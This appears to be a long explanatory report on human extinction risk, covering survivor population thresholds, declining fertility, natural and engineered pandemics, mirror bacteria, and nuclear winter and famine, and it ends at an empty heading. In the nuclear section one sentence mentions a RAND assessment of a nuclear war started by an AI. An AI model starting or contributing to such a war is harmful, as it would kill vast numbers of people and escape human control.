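Larger founder groups have populated whole continents. In 2005 the geneticist Jody Hey estimated that the first Americans had an effective size of about 70, which at the usual ratio of effective to actual size means 350 to 700 people. For the first Australians, The Conversation reports a preliminary estimate of 250 and infers that at least several thousand people arrived at around the same time. Rodriguez also cites Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million of whom are alive today, descended from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.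 Unlike the last people on Earth, though, they lived among much larger societies.

A more dramatic but disputed example comes from Hu and colleagues (2023), who inferred from the genomes of living people that our ancestors shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for some 117,000 years. If so, a very small population survived for thousands of generations. However, Cousins and Durvasula later found the evidence for this bottleneck insufficient, and Deng, Nielsen and Song concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact, so it is safer not to rely on it when arguing that a small number of people could repopulate the Earth.

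### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez considered three levels of destruction from a catastrophe that kills much of humanity, and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed at first | People left | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
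| 99.99% | 800,000 | Similar damage, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In all three cases she expects more deaths after the initial disaster, from hunger and fighting over supplies. But the fewer people are left, the longer the remaining food and fuel will last. She calls the time before they run out the grace period. It might be less than a year if half the population survived, but she expects it to be more than a decade if 800,000 people did. With that few people, spoilage would be a bigger problem than shortage.

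She also expects the damage to vary greatly from place to place. A nuclear winter might end farming across the Northern Hemisphere while people in New Zealand continued to fish and grow potatoes. In her view, repopulation would take a single group of 100 to 1,000 people with enough of both sexes. However, that range accounts only for genetic diversity, and simulations by Vaesen and colleagues suggest that 1,000 people could still die out if they had too few births.

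Survivors might be too scattered to form such a group. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to meet another. She thinks many bands would meet within a generation, especially near rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Bands might avoid one another for fear of disease, but she doubts that thousands of them would all do so for decades.

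Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate. She calls the study a first step, and she spent only about an hour on some of its central questions, including whether scattered survivors could withstand droughts and epidemics.

### Independent groups and a common cause

To show how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction, Rodriguez imagines 800,000 survivors in 800 groups of 1,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

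The risk of extinction depends heavily on the number of groups. If the same 800,000 people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group still had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction would be 0.99^80, or 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too high for a group that large. At 90%, the chance of human extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

The calculation also fits her guess about the turning point. In groups of 1,000, 80,000 survivors would form 80 groups and face a 45% chance of extinction, while 8,000 would form eight groups and face a 92% chance.

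These results assume that the groups' fates are independent, but Rodriguez warns that they might not be. A nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and if only one region remained habitable, a single drought or war could kill everyone in it.

Suppose, then, that there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) of a common cause that kills all 800 groups. The total chance of extinction becomes:

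0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99^800 ≈ 0.0503

The chance that all the groups die out is then about 5%, more than 150 times the original answer, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Making the groups hardier would barely reduce it. Even if each had only a 50% chance of dying out, the total would still be 5%.

### Slow extinction after a collapse

Survivors might also last for centuries and then die out. A population is most vulnerable while it is small, and slow growth keeps it small for longer. At 0.8% a year, the rate in the basic Neanderthal model, 300 people would take about 440 years to become 10,000. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, they would take about 160 years. Faster growth also limits inbreeding, because the effective population size rises in fewer generations.

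In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez considers the possibility that survivors never rebuild and a later disaster kills them. She guesses that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Humans have survived far longer than that without modern technology, so she thinks they would probably have enough time to rebuild.

*Population After a Catastrophe* (2023), a report by CEARCH, a research group that looks for neglected causes, is less optimistic. Someone who wanted one or two children before the disaster would probably not want five after it, so the population might recover slowly or not at all. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, it would take about 2,000 years to grow from one billion to eight billion. According to the report, eventual extinction is likely if society remains pre-industrial for that long. But a world of a billion farmers would be far from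 extinction, and it would take another disaster to kill them all.

### Falling birth rates

Humanity could in principle die out without any catastrophe if people had too few children. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) project that this could happen by 2394. They found that the ratio of children under five to people aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024. They assumed that it would keep falling by 7.5% every five years and that death rates at each age would not change.

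On that assumption, the world would have 2.8 billion people in 2124, about 17 million in 2224 and fewer than 2,000 in 2324. The last births would come around 2299, and the last person would die 95 years later. United Nations data gave a similar result, with extinction in 2430.

The arithmetic is correct, but it extends a five-year trend for 370 years and treats the world as one population. Some groups have many more children than others, and their share of the total grows over time.

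If 99% of the world's 8 billion people belonged to groups that halved in size every generation, and the other 1% belonged to groups that grew by half, the total population would at first shrink by 49% per generation. After ten generations, the shrinking groups would have about 8 million members, but the growing ones would have gone from 80 million to more than 4 billion. Extending the initial 49% decline over all ten generations would wrongly predict a total of about 10 million, still falling.

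CEARCH objects that children do not always inherit their parents' preference for large families, and that such groups tend to become more like everyone else as they expand. This could slow or stop their growth. In the example, the growing groups would start to shrink if more than a third of their children in each generation left and adopted the majority's habits. Small religious communities such as the Hutterites in North America have kept high birth rates for generations, but nobody knows whether a group of a billion people could do the same.

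CEARCH points out a second check on the decline. If the population fell far enough, people could no longer maintain global trade and industry. Contraceptives and pensions would become scarce, and parents would again need children to work on farms and look after them in old age. Birth rates would probably rise long before only a few thousand people were left. Low fertility could cause extinction only if every group in the world kept having too few children for centuries, however much its circumstances changed.

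A physical loss of fertility would be more dangerous, because it could affect everyone, including people who want children. Swanson and Tayman calculate that if all births had stopped in 2024, the last person would die by 2134. They mention research showing a worldwide decline in sperm counts, but they think a complete end to births is unlikely in our lifetimes.

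## Pandemics and mirror bacteria

An infectious disease could in principle reach every community that has contact with the rest of the world. But epidemics usually end before everyone is infected, and most infected people recover. A disease could cause extinction only if it overcame both limits and also killed the people in refuges, either by getting in or by persisting outside until they came out.

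### Why epidemics burn out

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, *R0*, which is the average number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. With an *R0* of 5, one case leads to five, and those lead to 25. But as the epidemic grows, more of the people each patient could have infected are already immune or dead. Once fewer than one person in five can still catch the disease, each patient infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic starts to shrink.

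A short equation gives *z*, the share of the population that catches the disease before it burns out:

*z* = 1 − exp(−*R0* × *z*)

It applies to a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. On average, each patient has *R0* contacts close enough to pass on the disease. If a share *z* of the population falls ill, there are *R0* × *z* such contacts per person. If these contacts are spread at random, the chance that a particular person has none is exp(−*R0* × *z*). People with no such contact never catch the disease, so this chance must equal 1 − *z*, the share of the population that never falls ill.

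For a well-mixed world of 8.2 billion people, the equation gives these results:

| *R0* | Share never infected | People never infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 0.7% | 57 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 370,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,500 |

Measles, one of the most contagious human diseases, has an *R0* of roughly 12 to 18. A new disease that spread as easily could infect almost everyone in a well-mixed world. At an *R0* of about 23, the expected number of people who escape infection falls below one.

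Even then, the disease would have to kill nearly everyone who caught it. If a disease with an *R0* of 15 killed 99.9% of the people it infected, about 8.2 million would recover, compared with the 2,500 who never fell ill. Rodriguez would expect extinction if only 80,000 to 8,000 people survived, so a disease could leave alive only one person in 100,000 to one in a million. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it hardly ever spreads between people.

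### Why a real epidemic would miss more people

Real populations are not well mixed. A shop assistant in a large city may meet hundreds of people a day, while a herder in a remote valley may meet the same few relatives for months. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the world's people had only a tenth as many risky contacts as everyone else. With an *R0* of 15, each of them would have 1.5 such contacts on average, and 22% would have none. About 18 million people would then escape infection, instead of 2,500. This calculation still leaves out people with no outside contact.

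People also change their behaviour when they see others dying. They stay at home and keep away from strangers, and governments close borders, as American Samoa did in 1918. The equation omits this, because *R0* stays the same however frightened people become. A deadlier disease would probably provoke a stronger reaction, so high lethality tends to slow the spread, unless the disease spreads widely before anyone notices it.

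### How disease can drive a species extinct

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals. In the simplest models, a parasite that depends on one host species always dies out before its host does, because the hosts become too few to keep it spreading. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) reviewed the ways a real disease could still drive its host extinct and compared them with field studies. The two that field studies mentioned most often were a small population before the epidemic and a reservoir, which is another source of infection, such as a second species that carries the disease. A small population can die out by chance before the disease does. A reservoir keeps infecting the last members of a species after they have become too few to sustain an epidemic themselves.

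In the equation above, patients have fewer contacts as others die, so the disease spreads more slowly. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that an epidemic can also wipe out its host if each individual keeps meeting the same number of others, however few are left. Sexually transmitted diseases may work this way, since someone who loses a partner may look for another. In a simple model with constant contacts, a disease that killed everyone it infected would eventually destroy the population at any *R0* above 1.

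An epidemic might reduce humanity's 8.2 billion people to many small groups, each vulnerable to a second outbreak or a run of bad luck. Contact rates seem less likely to stay constant, because survivors scattered across a continent would rarely meet, though they might gather around the remaining stores of food.

### Extinctions among animals

Disease has seldom been recorded as the cause of a species' extinction. Smith, Acevedo-Whitehouse and Pedersen (2009), in *The role of infectious diseases in biological conservation*, report that it contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500. The true share could be higher, because disease may leave little trace in the historical record. Even where disease contributed, hunting, habitat loss or introduced predators often did much of the damage.

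Two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, are among the clearest examples of extinction linked to disease. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899, and within about a decade both native species had vanished. Wyatt and colleagues (2008) tested DNA from museum specimens and found a blood parasite in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in those collected before. The native rats lived only on this island, and the black rats were a reservoir that could keep infecting them.

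A skin fungus called chytrid has done far more damage. Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked it to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them probably extinct. Lambert and colleagues (2020) disputed the evidence behind many of these cases, but biologists agree that chytrid has caused severe losses. The fungus can survive on species that tolerate it and for a time in water, so it persists when a vulnerable species becomes rare. Many of its victims lived in only a few mountain streams, whereas humans live on every continent and can work out how a disease spreads.

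### The Americas after 1492 and the world in 1918

The worst human example is the spread of European and African diseases through the Americas. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population had fallen by roughly 90% by 1600. Smallpox, measles and other infections arrived one after another among people with no immunity to them, and war, enslavement and hunger added to the deaths. Many communities disappeared, but about six million people remained.

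The 1918 influenza reached most of the world within months but killed only about 1% to 5% of the population. We can learn little from either disaster about a disease that kills almost everyone it infects, but both show that when an infection crosses whole continents, its effects vary greatly from place to place.

### The concern about engineered pandemics

Natural diseases evolve under constraints that a human designer might avoid. A pathogen that kills every host can't persist, and one that kills quickly often has less time to spread. Many researchers worry that advances in biology could let people produce a pathogen more dangerous than any natural one. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Both figures include outcomes short of extinction.

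*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two scenarios. In the "wildfire" scenario, a disease spreads so fast and is so dangerous that essential workers fall ill or stay at home, and food, water, power and law enforcement fail. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone realises how serious it is.

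In both scenarios civilisation collapses, but extinction would require something more. Even a stealth pandemic would miss people who had no contact with outsiders while it spread.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, thought extinction from a biological weapon was extremely unlikely but could not rule it out. They estimated the risk in three ways, with results that differed by several orders of magnitude. The highest estimate came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford, where the median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Of the other two methods, one started from the risk of laboratory accidents and the other from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, and both had to assume how often a huge disaster would end in extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie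 concluded that even the lowest estimates could justify spending on prevention, because so many future lives were at stake.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are far too high for the evidence behind them. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, an essay series on his blog, he stresses how many things would have to go wrong at once. A pathogen would have to spread extremely well, kill nearly everyone, defeat public health measures and reach people in very remote places. Someone would also have to be able and willing to release it. Most states and terrorist groups want something from the people who survive their attacks, so few would have reason to kill everybody.

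Thorstad also examines Ord's evidence, which includes past plagues, laboratory escapes and state weapons programmes. He thinks it shows that biological disasters happen but comes nowhere near supporting a figure of 1 in 30. He also objects to the survey, because people who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are likely to take such risks unusually seriously.

Researchers who worry about engineered pandemics reply that they cannot publish their most worrying scenarios without helping someone carry them out. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios would work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted mass death, tried and failed to use anthrax as a weapon in the 1990s, though it killed people with nerve gas. The cult shows that the motive exists, but not that anyone could act on it in a way that threatens the whole species.

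Thorstad's case is strongest against claims about extinction. Far fewer things would have to go wrong for a pandemic to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. His criticism therefore lowers engineered pandemics more in a ranking by extinction risk alone than in a ranking by expected deaths.

### What mirror bacteria would be

All these arguments concern diseases that need living hosts. *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on this fact in arguing that a pandemic that infected only humans would end when the infected had died, and people could then leave their bunkers. If animals carried it too, the post suggests, survivors could wear protective suits and disinfect their food. When a commenter asked about mirror bacteria, the author agreed that this was the greatest biological risk they knew of, though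 still a low one.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed because they differ like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so mirror bacteria could not evolve from existing life and someone would have to make them.

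Biologists once thought this difference might make mirror life safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), George Church and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could form a self-contained system that did not affect other organisms. Church later joined 37 other scientists in a public warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risks were serious.

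### Why the immune system might fail

The body detects bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules on them. Most of these receptors would not fit the mirror versions, so the initial immune response might never start. The slower part of the immune system, which produces antibodies, usually depends on that response. It also needs cells to cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, but the enzymes that cut them have trouble with mirror proteins. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

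Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying. They could not use many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the body contains enough of them for growth to be possible. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that even slow growth could kill if almost nothing removed the bacteria. The bacteria could do the harm through their numbers alone, without toxins.

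Nobody can directly test how deadly mirror bacteria would be to people, so Cooper and Sweere look at patients born with either of two rare genetic conditions. Each condition disables a part of the immune system that mirror bacteria would probably evade, and at least 40% of patients die despite intensive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more defences than either condition disables, so the death rate could be higher. But even a 90% death rate would be far from enough to cause extinction in a single wave.

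If the remaining defences work in parallel, those that still function might make up for those that fail, but if each one depends on the one before, a single failure could disable the rest. Some parts of the immune system respond to molecules of either handedness. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that the anthrax bacterium has an outer coat made of mirror-form amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. They conclude that the body would not be completely defenceless, but they would not want to rely on this response for survival.

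### Why waiting in a shelter would not be enough

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill more bacteria than anything else. Phages could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium because its machinery could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly than their ordinary competitors, but their numbers could still rise if they died much less often.

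Mirror bacteria might therefore live in soil and water without any human host. Animals, travellers and ocean currents could carry them to new places. Cooper and Sweere think that many of these arrivals would fail, but that people could almost never remove an established population. They also describe an experiment in which researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. But a living cell is more fragile than DNA, and drying or extreme temperatures would harm mirror bacteria about as much as ordinary ones.

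If mirror bacteria spread worldwide, a shelter with five years of food would only postpone the danger. Ordinary epidemics fade while people wait, but these bacteria might be more common after five years than when people entered the shelter. Survivors would need clean air and water for as long as the bacteria remained outside, possibly forever, and would have to replace their filters and grow uncontaminated food. Plants would be at risk too, so farming might fail even where people had avoided infection.

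Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction" of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not claim that every person would die. Some existing antibiotics have no handedness and should still work, though antibiotics usually need help from the immune system to clear an infection, and the bacteria could evolve resistance. The group thinks treatments and resistant crops could not stop the bacteria from spreading worldwide but might protect people in some places. Extinction would then depend on whether any community could maintain that protection for generations.

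Mirror bacteria therefore come closer than any ordinary disease to meeting the conditions for extinction. They might spread almost everywhere and persist longer than any store of food. Nobody knows whether they would kill nearly everyone they infected, and there could be no direct evidence of this unless someone created them.

### Doubts about the warning

The scientists who have studied the danger most closely are often the ones who first warned about it. Cooper signed the 2024 paper, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises meetings about the risk. Their article is therefore not an independent check, although this does not make their biology wrong.

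The best-known critic is Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist who makes mirror-image molecules and declares competing interests. He stresses that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, since nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Bacteria also contain complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. Mirror versions of these sugars might provoke a stronger immune response than experiments on isolated molecules suggest. Zhu agrees that mirror organisms could be harmful, but thinks it is too early to restrict research that might lead to them.

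Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not sign the warning, raise a more speculative doubt. Scientists have never grown most of the world's microbes in a laboratory, and some could conceivably be mirror life already. If so, other organisms may be able to cope with it. They stress that there is no evidence for this, and still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

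It is uncertain how soon anyone could create mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of ten to 30 years. Nicotra also signed the 2024 warning. Even the later date would leave several decades of this century in which someone could create them.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

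Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence shows they are safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. They consider laboratory containment insufficient because accidents happen and someone could later remove any safeguards built into the bacteria. A rare escape is manageable for most pathogens, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be irreversible. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

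In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines before mirror life can be created. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and says that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has convened an international *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* to recommend ways to prevent anyone from creating it.

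There is much less agreement about what to restrict. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make longer-lasting medicines. Participants in an expert meeting summarised by the UK government (2025) warned that banning everything called "mirror life" could stop this work. At a 2026 debate in Geneva, reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, the science adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow limits instead of a sweeping global framework.

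The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line because it could be a step towards a living cell. Zhu's group has been working on a simplified one since 2016, and he expects it to speed up the search for new drugs. He would not impose restrictions until someone has built an ordinary cell from its parts, since a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Adamala and colleagues want barriers in place earlier, so that anyone trying to create mirror bacteria would still face several difficult and expensive steps.

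## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

A nuclear war could kill people through explosions, fallout (radioactive dust that comes down afterwards), and famine if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for years. The explosions and fallout would do most of their harm near the targets and downwind. Only the famine could reach every continent, so most of the debate about extinction concerns the smoke.

### How many weapons there are

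Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The United States and Russia held 83% of the stockpiled weapons. The world total has fallen from more than 70,000 in the 1980s and is still falling, but only because these two countries are dismantling old warheads. The estimated number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

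A state at war would probably keep some weapons back to deter other enemies. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, assumes that each side would use half its stockpile. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, and all its scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere.

### Blast and fallout

Even if all 9,745 stockpiled warheads exploded and each burned 100 square kilometres, several times the area that burned at Hiroshima, they would burn less than a million square kilometres, or about 0.7% of the world's land. The share of people killed would be much larger, because so many live in cities. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, used against targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe, would directly kill 360 million people. No nuclear-armed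 state lies in the Southern Hemisphere, although Australia hosts military facilities that an enemy of the United States might attack.

Fallout spreads further. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil and coats it with radioactive material. According to the National Academies, particles wider than about 0.03 millimetres fall within hours, and those wider than 0.01 millimetres within about a day. The heaviest fallout therefore lands downwind of the explosion, where it can kill people who have no shelter.

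Fallout also weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the level is 1,000 units after one hour, it is about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Finer particles can circle the globe, but they lose much of their radioactivity before they land, and air takes many months to mix between the hemispheres.

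Past nuclear tests give a rough idea of the radiation dose far from any target. Between 1945 and 1980, states exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere, equal to 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average dose worldwide peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. A dose of about 4,000 millisieverts in a short time kills about half of untreated people. A war would release its fallout within days instead of decades, so the dust would contain more short-lived radioactivity and the doses would be higher. But even a thousand times the 1963 dose would be 110 millisieverts, enough to cause extra cancers but far too little to kill a population. Congress left fallout out of the National Academies' review, so there is no equally recent official assessment of fallout.

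### From burning cities to a darker sky

Heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a single column of smoke. A firestorm does not always form. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much area as the one at Hiroshima, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

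The smoke's effect on the climate depends mainly on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes most smoke out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, so smoke there can last for years. The boundary lies at about 7 km over the poles and up to 20 km over the equator. The smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 km.

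Smoke can also keep rising after the fire has gone out. Soot, the black carbon in smoke, absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke with it. Satellites tracked some of the smoke from Australia's 2019–20 wildfires as it rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March.

Researchers have most often simulated a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The National Academies calculate from several of these simulations that the world would cool by up to 1.4°C on average. Each extra tonne has less effect than the one before, since soot can only block the light that still gets through. In the largest war Xia studied, which produces 150 million tonnes of soot, farmland would be up to 14.8°C colder. For comparison, the whole world was about 5°C colder on average during the last ice age.

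The cooling would vary by place and season. Land responds within weeks, while the upper ocean takes about a decade, so coasts and islands would stay milder than continental interiors. Soot from a war in the Northern Hemisphere would take about two years to peak over much of the Southern Hemisphere, where the land would cool less. In most simulations, the dimming lasts seven to ten years.

A nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, because hot smoke speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Bardeen and colleagues (2021), whose work the National Academies review, simulated the largest war and found that the world lost up to 75% of its ozone. The smoke would block the extra ultraviolet light at first, so levels at the ground would rise about eight years after the war, when harvests might otherwise be recovering.

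### Xia's estimates of famine

Xia and colleagues fed the temperatures, rainfall and sunlight from climate simulations into models of the world's fisheries and four main crops: maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat all their stores in the first year. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

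| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

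Calories from the four crops fall by 7% in the smallest war, by up to 50% in a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the largest war. The losses are greatest in the north. In the largest war, the food available in the United States, Russia and China falls by about 99%, compared with 67% in India. Australia could still feed its people, because it grows a lot of wheat and would stay warm enough. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries.

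These estimates leave out some effects that would make the famine worse, including killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. They also leave out ways to reduce it, such as planting hardier crops or moving farms to warmer places. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) found that world maize production would fall by 80% after the largest war, or by 87% if damage from ultraviolet light is included. Switching to varieties that ripen quickly in cool weather would raise production by about 10% compared with not adapting.

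### What a tenth of the food could do

A 90% loss of food would cause the worst famine in history, but the remaining tenth could still feed hundreds of millions of people. The world's food supply is about 2,855 calories per person per day. A tenth of the supply for 8.2 billion people would feed 820 million at that level, or 1.2 billion at 1,911 calories, the minimum that Xia and colleagues use. By their figures, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in their data would still be fed after the largest war.

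The number of survivors depends on who gets the food. If it were shared equally, each person would have fewer than 300 calories a day and everyone would starve. Xia's totals are for a case in which as many people as possible get enough to live on and the rest get nothing. In a real famine, more food would be wasted, because people would eat for months before they starved, and armies and rich households would take more than they needed.

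If fighting and spoilage destroyed half the remaining food, and the people who held the other half ate as much as the average person does today, about 410 million people would still have enough. Hoarding could therefore add hundreds of millions of deaths, but it would also make it less likely that everyone starved, since the people with the food would live.

Some groups would not depend on farms. Sea fishing supplies only about 0.5% of the world's calories, which is too little to replace the lost harvests but enough to keep about 50 million people alive on the minimum ration. Xia and colleagues expect catches to fall less than harvests. Half the present catch could feed 25 million people, if they had boats and could run them.

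### The dispute over soot

These death tolls depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which researchers have debated for years. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues, some of whom worked on Xia's study, argue that a large amount would, because modern cities contain a great deal of fuel and the sun would lift the smoke high into the stratosphere. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) found that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs could cool the world for years.

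Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos disagree. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated the same war but started with the explosion and the spread of the fire, instead of assuming an amount of soot. Only about 0.8 million tonnes of soot entered the stratosphere at first, and the cooling was slight, brief and mostly around the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two sides, traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire each side expects.

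Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped the simulation too early, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended their wind speed, but agreed that the effect of clouds needed more work. The National Academies cite several studies in which condensation raised the smoke by several kilometres. In one of them, Tarshish and Romps (2022) concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations to study how high firestorm smoke rises.

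A third team, Wagman and colleagues (2020), simulated individual smoke columns and then their effect on the climate in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. ZME Science reports that in the simulations, fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. Even the soot from the city fires cleared faster than in simulations from Robock's side of the debate.

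The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not decide which side was right. Using the Australian wildfires as a test case, they estimated that about a quarter of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, though the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate. Only about 2.5% of that smoke was soot. Some simulations of nuclear war assume pure soot, which would rise higher and stay up longer than mixed smoke. Burning cities might produce blacker smoke than forests, but nobody has measured the difference. The other substances in smoke also block sunlight, so simulating a more realistic mixture could make the predicted winter shorter but darker.

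The National Academies conclude that there has been too little modelling and recommend that several teams run the same scenarios and compare results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the panel urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases. The United Nations has since appointed its own panel of 21 scientists, who are due to report in 2027.

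Settling the dispute could change the expected death toll of a regional war by hundreds of millions or more, but it would have much less effect on the estimated chance of extinction. Such a war would not cause a worldwide famine if the Los Alamos team is right, and even the largest war would leave food for about a billion people if Robock's side is right. Luke Oman, one of Robock's co-authors on the 2007 paper, said in a 2012 interview that the chance of extinction after a war with 150 million tonnes of soot was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This was a personal judgement, but he took nuclear winter seriously. Rodriguez also thought extinction very unlikely in her scenario combining a nuclear winter with the deaths of 90% of people, and the RAND team reached a similar view of a war started by an AI.

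### Islands that could feed themselves

Boyd and Wilson (2022) chose their five island refuges for a severe nuclear winter by first asking which countries could still feed their people, then comparing how well each society might hold together. Iceland is the surprising choice because it lies far north, but it has fewer than 400,000 people to feed and a very large fishing fleet.

Food alone would not keep a modern society running. In a case study, Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand depended on trade for essential parts and had weak points in its energy supply. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so without imports its tractors, trucks and fishing boats would soon run short of fuel. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures like these could cause a rapid breakdown even in a country with plenty of food. Many New Zealanders might then die, but the pastures and fishing grounds would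 remain, and a few thousand people could live off them without a national economy. Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand, which could strain supplies but would also add to the number of survivors there.

### Food that needs little sunlight

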